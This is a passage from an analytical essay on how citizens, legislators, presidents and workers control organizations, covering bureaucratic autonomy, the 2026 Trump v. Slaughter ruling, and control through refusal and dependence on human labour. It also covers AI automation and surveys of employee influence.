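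In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had denounced the plan on the floor two years earlier. Pinchot won over scientists, women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act had not provided for. His bureau mailed more than 9 million circulars a year. One politician complained that Pinchot "reverses the proceeding" of Congress, which tried to find out what people wanted.

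A year later Harvey Wiley, who ran the same department's chemistry bureau, completed a twenty-year campaign for a national food and drug law. More than a hundred organizations backed him, and according to Carpenter he and his associates wrote the act themselves.

The Post Office had few scientists, and Congress at first resisted its plans for new services because the department was running a large deficit. Postal officials reduced the deficit and found allies among farmers, journalists, businesses and moral reformers. They won savings banks in 1910, despite opposition from bankers' associations, and won a parcel service in 1912. The department also had a powerful force for suppressing pornography and gambling. When President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use it against their political opponents after 1905, postal officials refused.

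Carpenter attributes these successes to each agency's reputation, based on real ability, for doing something nobody else could do, and to its support from groups so varied that no single party or interest could withdraw it. A politician who attacked the agency would have offended some of his own supporters. Carpenter argues that this made it politically damaging to ignore what officials wanted.

The Interior Department won less independence than either of them, though it seemed better placed. It managed vast public lands, paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state and received more than $100 million in 1902 to irrigate the West. But it ran the pensions as congressional Republicans and the main veterans' association wished, and it wasted the irrigation money, after which Congress put its projects under outside review. Agriculture was among the smallest departments and Interior among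 the largest, so neither size nor formal power can account for the difference.

Carpenter's cases are less convincing evidence that officials defeated elected politicians in general. Roosevelt supported both the transfer of the forests and the food law, so Pinchot and Wiley had the president on their side when they beat the Speaker. The postal officials' refusal is better evidence, because they resisted both the president and his party in Congress. None of these cases shows that citizens lost, either. Many citizens evidently wanted safer food, and some would have been appalled if the government had used its vice inspectors against the president's opponents.

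An agency that relies on outside support can also end up serving its supporters. Philip Selznick found this at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he described how the TVA ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, an organization of mostly better-off farmers. These allies shielded the TVA from local opposition and in return gained influence inside it. Its farm staff resisted other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenants and conserve soil. The TVA also abandoned its early policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs.

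Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders get a visible role but little power, from informal co-optation, in which they get power that the agency does not openly acknowledge. Local farmers' associations mostly got the visible role, while the colleges and the Farm Bureau got the power. Carpenter's emphasis on varied support helps explain this outcome. Pinchot could risk annoying some ranchers because he had many other supporters, whereas the TVA's farm programme depended on one closely connected group.

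### Control without visible effort

In the 1980s several American political scientists argued that Congress controlled agencies much better than it seemed to. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran used the example of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The FTC had challenged whole industries in the 1970s. In 1979 and 1980 Congress attacked it, restricted its powers and briefly let its funding lapse. Many observers concluded that the agency had been out of control and had finally gone too far.

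Weingast and Moran looked instead at the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC. In the late 1970s, senators who had encouraged the commission's campaigns left, and less sympathetic ones replaced them. Weingast and Moran found that the kinds of cases the FTC brought changed over the years along with ratings of how liberal the subcommittee's members were. On their account, the FTC had been following its overseers all along, and got into trouble because the subcommittee's membership changed faster than the agency could adjust.

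Carpenter's history supports the same conclusion for an earlier period. Congress had designed the FTC and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railways, to be independent of party politics, but he writes that both took their orders from the dominant coalitions in Congress. In 1920 Congress told the ICC to plan railway mergers. The ICC took nine years to adopt a plan, and it asked Congress three years in a row to relieve it of the job.

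In *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), Terry Moe objected that Weingast and Moran had not shown how a subcommittee made the FTC obey, and had left out presidents, courts and the commission's own leaders and staff. The FTC's revival had begun under President Nixon's appointees, after damning outside reports in 1969. If public opinion in favour of consumers influenced both senators and commissioners, their choices would correlate even if neither group controlled the other. Moe's objection doesn't show that the FTC was autonomous, but it makes the correlation weak evidence of who controlled the agency.

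Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz suggested in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that legislators can oversee agencies in two ways. They can use "police patrols", inspecting agencies themselves for misconduct, or "fire alarms", giving affected people rights to information, hearings and lawsuits and then waiting for complaints. The second method takes legislators very little time, and when they rely on it, a lack of oversight hearings may mean only that nobody has complained.

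But oversight that relies on complaints works best for people who know they have been harmed and have the resources to complain. A trade association will notice a rule that costs its members $10 million. If another rule costs a million consumers $10 each, each consumer has as little reason to act as a small shareholder does. This kind of oversight can therefore keep an agency responsive to organized interests while most citizens have little influence over it.

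Legislators can also give more detailed instructions at the start. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan measured the length of American state laws on medical care for the poor and of labour laws in parliamentary democracies, assuming that a longer law on the same subject leaves officials less room. In the American states, legislatures wrote longer laws when they were at odds with the executive and had the resources. They wrote shorter ones when they had other ways of correcting an agency later. A vague law may therefore mean that legislators trust the agency or are confident in some other control. But a law's length can't show whether officials followed it, and an agency like Wiley's may have drafted the detail itself.

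### The agency that nobody corrects

Suppose a drug regulator issues 50 rules in ten years and the legislature overturns none of them. Its officials may have called the relevant committee before each rule and dropped anything the chairman disliked. Or the committee may have hated 20 of the rules but left them alone because overturning them would have infuriated doctors and patients. The official record is the same in both cases, but the legislature controls the regulator only in the first. Caughey and colleagues take this problem, known as observational equivalence, from the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins.

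The regulator's abandoned drafts and legislators' private opinions would help tell the two cases apart. Researchers more often wait for the politicians to change and see whether the agency follows, as Weingast and Moran did. Caughey and colleagues point out that this method limits researchers to public controversies and misses quiet intimidation. The agency may also have helped change the politicians' minds, in which case the influence ran the other way.

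A change in the power to punish is a better test, if what everyone wants stays roughly the same. When a politician gains the right to dismiss an agency's head, the agency has a strong reason to change its behavior if it has been resisting him, and no reason if it already obeys him. The United States has been making such a change on a large scale since 2025.

### Removing the heads of agencies

A 1914 law allowed the president to remove Federal Trade Commission members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for him six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled its 1935 decision. The Congressional Research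 Service concluded in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. In a separate 5–4 decision the same day, it left in place an order keeping Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in office while she challenges her dismissal (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that any change to the bank's independence "must come from Congress, not the courts" (quoted in the ABA Journal).

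The administration has also reduced job protections for lower-ranking officials. A 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands of additional posts into a category without the ordinary safeguards against dismissal. *Trump v. Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officials. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to agency heads.

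Legal protection can disappear quickly. The FTC's had lasted more than a century when the Court struck it down, fifteen months after the dismissals. The autonomy Carpenter described is harder to abolish this way because it never depended on legal protection. President Taft fired Pinchot in 1910, but the Forest Service kept the forests and continued to charge for their use. In Carpenter's account, the commissions whose members had legal protection were among the least autonomous agencies.

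Politicians can still wear down an agency's reputation, and Caughey and colleagues cite research on the federal disaster agency which found that reputations are fragile. A president could also replace an agency's experts with loyalists. He would meet less resistance, but he would still be Weber's amateur, with fewer subordinates who could tell him whether his orders would work.

### Control by citizens or by the president

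The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* argued that its decision returned power to the people. It relied on James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president on the community. If one person is responsible, voters know whom to blame. The majority also denied that the commissions had ever been independent of politics. It quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the three dissenters, which said that insulating an agency from the president tends to strengthen Congress.

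If the majority and Weingast and Moran are right about the commissions, the ruling mainly moved control from one set of elected politicians to another. Citizens gain only if they can direct the president better than they could direct Congress. They elect him once every four years, on all issues at once, and a president in his second term can't run again. But they can replace a president in a single election, whereas FTC commissioners served seven-year terms and could outlast a government that voters had rejected.

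Trump could have gained a Republican majority at the FTC without the dismissals. When he took office, the commission had two Republicans and three Democrats. He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later. That left two commissioners from each party and a vacancy he could fill with the Senate's consent, which would have given Republicans a majority of three to two.

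Trump ended the temporary deadlock and removed the opposition by firing the Democratic commissioners. Commissioners in the minority can rarely stop a decision, but they see the evidence and can alert Congress and citizens by objecting in public. Slaughter defended independence on the grounds that it lets commissioners decide on the merits and protect the public, as Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Independence of this kind would benefit citizens without giving them control over the agency.

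Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about who now held the commissions' powers. Congress had let the commissions make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it believed no president could fully control them. Gorsuch wrote that those powers "have just been reassigned to the President". Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto any bill to take it back. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators can block an override.

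The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to respond, such as barring a commission from acting without a minimum number of members or without votes from both parties. The president could veto those laws too. The Senate needs no new law to refuse to confirm his nominees, but refusing could leave an agency unable to act, which would do little for citizens who want it to act.

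So politicians can reduce officials' autonomy, and a president can do so without giving citizens more say. Whether Americans have gained or lost control of these agencies depends on who prevails when the president and most citizens disagree, and it is too early for a useful count of such cases. The ruling also makes it harder to measure AI's effect on public agencies. Researchers who compared citizens' influence over the FTC in 2024 and 2028 could easily mistake a change caused by the Supreme Court for an effect of AI.

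## Control through refusal, exit and dependence on human work

A president who can dismiss the head of every agency still needs thousands of officials to carry out his orders, taxpayers to pay for them and police officers to enforce them. Any of these people could refuse, even if no vote could have stopped the order. This is control through dependence, the influence people have because an organization needs work, money or obedience that they could withhold. Employees, customers and conscripts can have this influence without any formal say, and members with a vote may lack it.

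Counting who wins votes doesn't measure the influence people have when organizations depend on their work or taxes. A citizen whose vote changes nothing may still have some say as a nurse or a taxpayer, and he could lose that influence to AI even if the rules of the organizations he deals with stay the same.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organization lets them down. They can leave it or stop buying from it, which he called exit, or complain to its managers or some other authority, which he called voice. People who leave seldom explain why, so exit gives managers little detail about the problem. Managers can learn what is wrong from a complaint, but complaining takes effort and managers can ignore it.

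Hirschman noticed that exit can undermine voice. Nigeria's railways kept giving poor service as they lost customers to lorries. The customers who left would have complained the loudest, and public money made up for the lost fares, so the managers had little reason to improve. Exit puts pressure on an organization only if the organization needs the people who leave or what they bring. When a shareholder sells her shares, someone else buys them and the company loses no money, though a lower share price may worry its managers. A political party funded mainly by state subsidies can also lose members without losing much income.

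*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider 2020) applies Hirschman's ideas to online communities. It distinguishes effective voice, which produces a binding result through a transparent process, as a vote does, from affective voice, which is meant to move or persuade people. Commercial platforms give users many ways to express themselves but very few binding votes. They also weaken exit. A user who leaves one forum in disgust usually stays on the platform, and the company may profit because her departure gives its advertisers more information about her.

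Yet people without a binding vote can sometimes force out a leader. In 2015 volunteer moderators on Reddit, who had no formal say in the company, closed many of its forums after it dismissed an employee they relied on. The chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned about a week later. Her post was temporary and she had also disagreed with her board about growth, so the moderators may have forced out a leader whose position was already weak. In 2023 moderators closed thousands of forums over new charges for outside apps, but the company threatened to replace those who kept their forums closed. Most forums reopened, and the charges took effect.

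### Orders that need acceptance

Chester Barnard, the president of a New Jersey telephone company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the recipient accepts it. Isomura's *The Theory of Authority and Communication* (2021) describes this as locating the source of authority in individual consent. Barnard held that people accept an order only if they understand it, believe that it fits the organization's purpose, believe that it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are able to comply.

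People rarely check these conditions consciously. Barnard thought that people obey without question any order that falls within their "zone of indifference", which widens the more the rewards of belonging to the organization exceed the burdens. A well-paid clerk will accept a new office, a new form and a new boss, while a clerk who barely finds the job worthwhile will put up with much less. Leaders can therefore gain obedience by raising the rewards, so a compliant staff is not evidence that the staff would have chosen the same policy.

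The historian James Hoopes objected in 2003 that this bottom-up picture of power leaves out managers' ability to repress their subordinates. A worker who obeys because she would otherwise lose her home has accepted the order in Barnard's sense, but she has hardly any influence over it. Her influence depends on how much a refusal would harm her and how much it would harm her employer.

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Emerson turned this into a rule that one person's power over another equals the other's dependence on him. That dependence is greater the more the other wants what he supplies and the harder it is to get elsewhere. David Mechanic, writing in the same year, similarly attributed the power of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates to their control of access to people, information and equipment. Their power also depends on how long they have been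 in the organization, how central their position is and how hard they are to replace. A secretary who decides who sees the director may have more influence than a manager two ranks above her.

Automation can concentrate workers' leverage in a few people instead of destroying it. Suppose an agency loses $2 million for every week that its 500 case workers refuse to work, and needs ten weeks and $5 million to replace them. Their refusal would cost the agency $25 million, so leaders who believe the threat have reason to give way on any demand that costs less. Suppose software then takes over four-fifths of the cases and the agency keeps only 100 case workers. If the software can run without them, their refusal costs $400,000 a week for ten weeks plus $1 million for replacements, or $5 million in all. If the software stops without them, the agency still loses $2 million a week, and their refusal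 costs $21 million. A fifth of the original staff would then have 84 per cent of the leverage that all 500 had.

### Officials who make policy

Much refusal is quiet. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, judges, social workers and others who deal with citizens face to face. He argued that their individual decisions add up to their agency's policy. Politicians and senior officials still set the main terms, such as the level of a benefit and who can claim it. But the rules are often too numerous and contradictory to apply in full, and a police officer could not make an arrest for every offence he sees.

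American veterans' hospitals could at one time treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them later, a rule Congress had wanted partly to protect private practices from competition. According to Lipsky, doctors who wanted to treat other outpatients seem to have listed them for admissions that never happened. Once the hospitals were free to offer outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Its pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73, and 51 people moved straight from the list to the programme. The doctors had apparently been running their own outpatient policy despite the rule.

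In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under pressure from the federal government, adopted a rule to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused the offers went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees objected to sending people where they did not want to live, and worried especially about the elderly poor whites they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and found their files while others stayed lost. Managers of the projects failed to report vacancies. The plan didn't work, partly because there were too many applications for anyone to supervise the staff properly.

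Front-line officials can resist in this way because their managers depend on them. Recruiting and training a replacement always costs money, so every worker can get away with some disobedience, and civil service rules and unions make workers even harder to replace. Police officers who dislike a captain can enforce every parking rule until the public is furious with him. The captain can retaliate with bad shifts and unhelpful references. Lipsky describes the two sides as mutually dependent, with each giving the other some of what it wants.

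Citizens do not necessarily gain when officials drag their feet. Frey and Schneider, drawing on the legal scholar Heather Gerken, suggest that foot-dragging could count as effective voice because it lets citizens influence the government. This seems too generous. The veterans probably benefited from their doctors' disobedience, but the Boston officials helped some applicants at the expense of others and defeated a policy against segregation. Neither group of citizens could have made the officials act differently. The staff had the influence, and the citizens who did well were lucky in Barry's sense.

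### States that need workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from organizations to whole societies. In their account, people keep the economy and the state aligned with human preferences explicitly, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and implicitly, because neither system can run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A strike involves both kinds of control, since workers call it deliberately but it works only if the employer needs them.

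A state depends on its people for taxes, so it has a reason to keep them productive. It also depends on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and on human officials, who use their judgement in applying its laws. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff his security services. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance on citizens pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. On their account, the need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to pay for schools and extend political rights.

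Part of what they describe is people benefiting without having control. A government that builds schools because employers want skilled workers benefits children, who have nothing to withhold from it. If AI removed the need for skilled workers, the children could lose their schools but not their influence over the government, since they never had any. Adults who could refuse to pay taxes or serve in the army do have some influence.

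Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the economy. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left other work for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in nearly all mental work, so most income would no longer go to workers. Unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI instead, and consumers would have less to spend.

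But the steady labour share is a poor measure of workers' influence. About a third of American employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth in the 2010s. Over that time employers kept spending most of their income on labour, but workers became much less able to refuse together. When a company needs a workforce but no particular worker, each worker's leverage depends on whether the others will join him in refusing.

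### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", which live on outside income such as oil revenue, as an example of states that can manage without their citizens' money. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to treat its citizens in much the same way. Paying everybody an income from those profits would not solve the problem, and might make it worse, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

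The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that the countries might have differed before they found oil. They compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. Oil income probably makes it easier for rulers to ignore citizens who already have little formal control, but it doesn't seem to destroy well-established formal control.

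Oil states also show that an organization can need people and still give them little influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose economies would stop without them, yet they have almost no say in how either country is run. Employers can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who strike. Weber made the same point about slaves, who did not rule the societies that depended on their labour.

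### When staff refuse

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The employees had unusual leverage. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all of its staff at once, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered to hire them. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which gave them a good reason to keep the company intact. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal was due to the letter.

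This was not member control. The board governed a non-profit whose declared duty was to humanity, not to staff or investors, and humanity had no vote on the dismissal or the reinstatement. The staff may have been right about what was best for the company, but they overruled the only people with a formal duty to the public.

Google's employees have had more varied results. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Later that year about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google stopped forcing such complaints into private arbitration, but refused to put an employee representative on its board. In April 2024 a much smaller group occupied offices to protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with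 the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Google needed its engineers in all three cases, but in 2024 it could easily do without the few who protested.

Even a large group of workers who are hard to replace can lose a strike. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally, and President Reagan dismissed the more than 11,000 who did not return. The government maintained a reduced flight schedule with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike, but rebuilding the workforce took years. The calculation for the 500 case workers leaves out the possibility that leaders who expect more strikes may accept a loss of $25 million to avoid conceding a demand worth $10 million.

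### Who can refuse and what they can achieve

An organization's dependence on people's work gives control to those it needs, who are often not its members. The employees at a union's head office can halt its work within a day, while a single member who withholds dues hardly affects it. Pensioners, by contrast, do little paid work and don't serve in armies, but governments court them because they vote. Formal control may be the only kind available to people whom no organization needs.

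Refusal also works better for stopping a decision than for choosing an alternative. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alfa unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. This helped end the coup within three days, but the officers didn't get to decide what would replace the Soviet Union. Google's employees similarly ended a contract and a legal practice, but failed to get a seat on the board, which would have given them a regular say. Collective bargaining is the main exception, because a union can combine the threat of a strike with its own proposal.

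Finally, control through refusal requires people who want to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states and ideologies drove people to murder and genocide even when they relied on human staff. They argue that this reliance still left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The collapse often came only after millions had died.

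The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men in July 1942 that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish town. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted at once, and others dropped out or avoided shooting during the day. Most did not refuse, though they could have done so with little risk, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people.

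*Barnard's Regret*, an article on Barnard's later thinking, reports that nearly two decades after his book, he thought moral responsibility might guide people's actions in organizations more powerfully than authority. The article suggests replacing his concept of "indifference" with ethical acceptance, meaning that staff follow an order when they consider it right. If this is correct, human staff protect outsiders only as far as they care about them. A state run by people is then safer than one run by obedient machines only where enough of those people would object.

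### From front-line officials to system designers

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to hand discretionary decisions about people to machines. Some Dutch agencies had largely done so by the end of the century. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), traced the change in the agencies that awarded student grants and enforced traffic laws. Officials at first judged each case themselves, then typed the facts into a computer that guided their decision. Eventually the computer decided nearly all routine cases without them.

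Bovens and Zouridis argued that the discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code. A designer who misreads the rule on students living away from home harms every applicant in that position, rather than the single applicant an official would harm. Like the 100 remaining case workers whose absence stops the software, the designers are probably harder to replace than the officials were. But they rarely meet applicants, so they have less chance to notice when a rule produces an absurd result. The study covered agencies that make large numbers of routine decisions, and its findings don't carry over directly to teachers or police officers.

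A later Australian scheme shows what can happen when front-line staff no longer have to approve each case. Officers used to investigate by hand when a welfare claimant's reported income did not match the tax records. From 2015 the government automated most of this work. The program spread each claimant's annual income evenly over the year and left claimants to disprove the debts it calculated. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on the cases, warned the head of her department in 2017 that claimants were getting false debts, but the scheme continued.

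If Taylor had refused to work on the cases, the program would have gone on producing debts. In 2019, after a legal challenge, the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Formal control worked in this case where control through dependence had failed, but it took several years.

Software can also weaken quiet resistance without replacing any workers. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (OECD, 2025) surveyed more than 6,000 firms about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Ninety per cent of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 per cent in Japan. Some managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable for the tools' decisions, or that the tools' logic was hard to follow.

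These figures measure how common the tools are, not how much discretion workers have lost. A firm counts as a user whether it has one simple monitoring program or software that runs the whole workplace, and the survey relied on managers' answers. Still, monitoring makes some kinds of resistance harder. If a computer had recorded who opened each file, the Boston officials could not have mislaid files so easily, though they could still have gone on strike.

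### How much of the work AI does

AI companies probably use AI more heavily than most other organizations. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. In September it added that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it.

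Both companies reported all these figures themselves, and both sell the technology they describe. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, and people supervised the part that Claude led. The share of code written by AI is also a weak guide to engineers' leverage. If Google's AI writes three-quarters of the code but the company cannot release any of it without engineers' approval, the engineers can still block all of it by refusing. They would have less leverage if approval became a formality that Google could drop.

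There is evidence that AI developers still need people for more than formal approval. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the models are improving quickly, but both cases still needed people to judge whether the research was any good.

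Workers may lose leverage before AI can do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. If fewer young people train as translators, for example, fewer translators will be left to object to automation, and employers will have more reason to adopt it.

Workers who see their replacement coming can still bargain over it. About 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their employers still needed people to unload the ships, and they agreed to limit automation at the ports in a contract that the workers approved the following February.

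## Choosing and measuring the baseline

To show that AI has reduced people's influence over an organization, a researcher has to measure that influence and compare it with a baseline. The most direct method is to count how often each side prevails when members and leaders disagree, but few organizations keep good enough records of their disagreements. Social scientists have more often asked people how much say they have. They have done so since the 1950s, mostly with employees, who seldom have the formal say that would make them members.

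### The control graph

*Control in Organizations* (Tannenbaum, 1962) reviewed a series of surveys, most of them from the University of Michigan, that used the same basic method. People rated how much say each level of their organization had over what happened there, usually on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings for each level and plotted the averages in order of rank. The slope of this control graph shows which levels have more say, and its height shows how much say all the levels have together.

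The table gives ratings by workers at two power plants, one newly automated, from a 1960 study by Mann and Hoffman that Tannenbaum discusses. Each total is the sum of the three ratings.

| Level | Older plant | Automated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2.64 | 3.12 |
| Foremen | 2.42 | 3.51 |
| Front office | 4.56 | 4.48 |
| Total | 9.62 | 11.11 |

The line is flatter in the automated plant, where the gap between the front office and the workers is 1.36 points instead of 1.92. It is also higher, because workers and foremen have more say while the front office has hardly any less. Tannenbaum thought results like these showed that the amount of control in an organization is not fixed, although many managers assumed that one group could gain only what another lost. A supervisor who takes suggestions from his staff, for example, may have more influence over them than one who ignores them, because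 they may respond better to his requests.

The two plants also show that automation need not reduce the say of the workers who remain. But the new plant employed fewer people, and a survey of its staff leaves out anyone who wasn't needed there. The questions also differed by level. To measure their own influence, workers rated how much say their foreman gave their group, but for the foremen and the front office, they rated influence over the whole plant. Workers may therefore have gained freedom in their own tasks without gaining influence over the plant.

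Tannenbaum reports similar patterns elsewhere. In 31 departments of one company, employees in the most productive third rated workers, supervisors and managers all higher for control than employees in the least productive third did. Of four unions, the two most effective had the most total control, and in the weakest neither members nor leaders had much. In more than a hundred local Leagues of Women Voters, members had more say in the effective branches than in the others, and leaders had no less. The unions and leagues are the best evidence here about member control, because the people giving the ratings were members who could vote.

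It is less clear that sharing control makes organizations perform better. A union's success may make its members feel that everyone in it matters. In an experiment with about 200 clerks, productivity rose when managers let them decide matters such as work assignments and holiday schedules. But it also rose in a comparison group whose control the managers had reduced, although morale there fell. Across thirty car dealerships, total control had no relation to performance.

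Total control can also rise while members lose every dispute. Tannenbaum defined control as intentionally affecting what another person or group does, which doesn't require any disagreement. If leaders welcome members' suggestions on small matters and overrule them on large ones, everyone could get a high rating. Dahl's count of disputes shows who gets their way in a conflict better than the control graph does, because one side's win is the other's defeat, but the control graph is the better measure of how much people influence one another.

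In the late 1970s the Industrial Democracy in Europe group, an international team of social scientists, combined similar ratings with a study of formal rules. It surveyed more than 130 workplaces in twelve countries and asked how much influence each group had over sixteen kinds of decision, from replacing tools to making large investments. In most countries workers had little influence and top managers had a great deal, and the team found much the same hierarchy when it went back in 1987. But workers' representatives tended to have more influence where laws and agreements gave them more rights. Formal rules evidently affect how much influence people have, even though they are a poor measure of it.

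### How much say employees report now

British researchers have surveyed employees about their work eight times since 1986, most recently in 2024. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* that 74 per cent of employees in 2024 had meetings at which they could give their views on what was happening in the organization. Only 28 per cent said they had a great deal or quite a lot of say in decisions that affected how they did their job. Such meetings were more common than in any earlier survey, but employees' influence was lower than in 1992.

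Lee compares the familiar account that ordinary people have lost their say to bureaucrats with reports of a "participatory renaissance". The British figures suggest that both can be true, since employees have more chances to speak but less influence when they do.

Gallie and colleagues also measured task discretion, meaning how much say employees have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. The share with high discretion fell from 44 per cent in 2012 to 34 per cent in 2024. Discretion had also fallen sharply between 1992 and 2001, and part of the later fall had happened by 2017, so the decline began long before employers had chatbots. Between 2017 and 2024 influence over wider decisions fell most among managers and professionals. Brexit and the pandemic came in the same seven years, so that fall can't confidently be attributed to AI.

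The American record is thinner. Before Thomas Kochan and his colleagues began a new survey, researchers had essentially no data on worker voice except from surveys in 1977 and 1995, according to MIT Sloan's *A new survey takes the pulse of worker voice in America*. The largest recent source is Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), which surveyed more than 18,000 workers early that year. It asked employees how much influence they had, alone or with their co-workers, and how much they should have. Sixty-nine per cent said they had less influence than they should over pay, 55 per cent over new technology and 48 per cent over working conditions. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports that 37 per cent said they had some or a lot of influence over new technology, while 71 per cent thought they should have that much.

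### Problems with asking people

A voice gap is the difference between the influence people think they should have and the influence they have. It can widen because people lose influence or because they come to expect more. In Gallup's survey, 74 per cent of employees with a bachelor's degree had a voice gap on pay, compared with 62 per cent of those with no more than a high school education. The graduates may well have had more influence but expected even more. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) found that workers with a union reported more influence over pay than other workers did, but larger gaps on working conditions and technology. The researchers attribute part of these larger gaps to unionized workers wanting more input. Someone who used the gap to measure lost control could therefore conclude that unions take control away from their members.

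Views about how much say people should have also depend on who is asked. In the older surveys Tannenbaum reviewed, workers in 98 per cent of the organizations thought workers had too little control, but no group of supervisors thought workers should have more.

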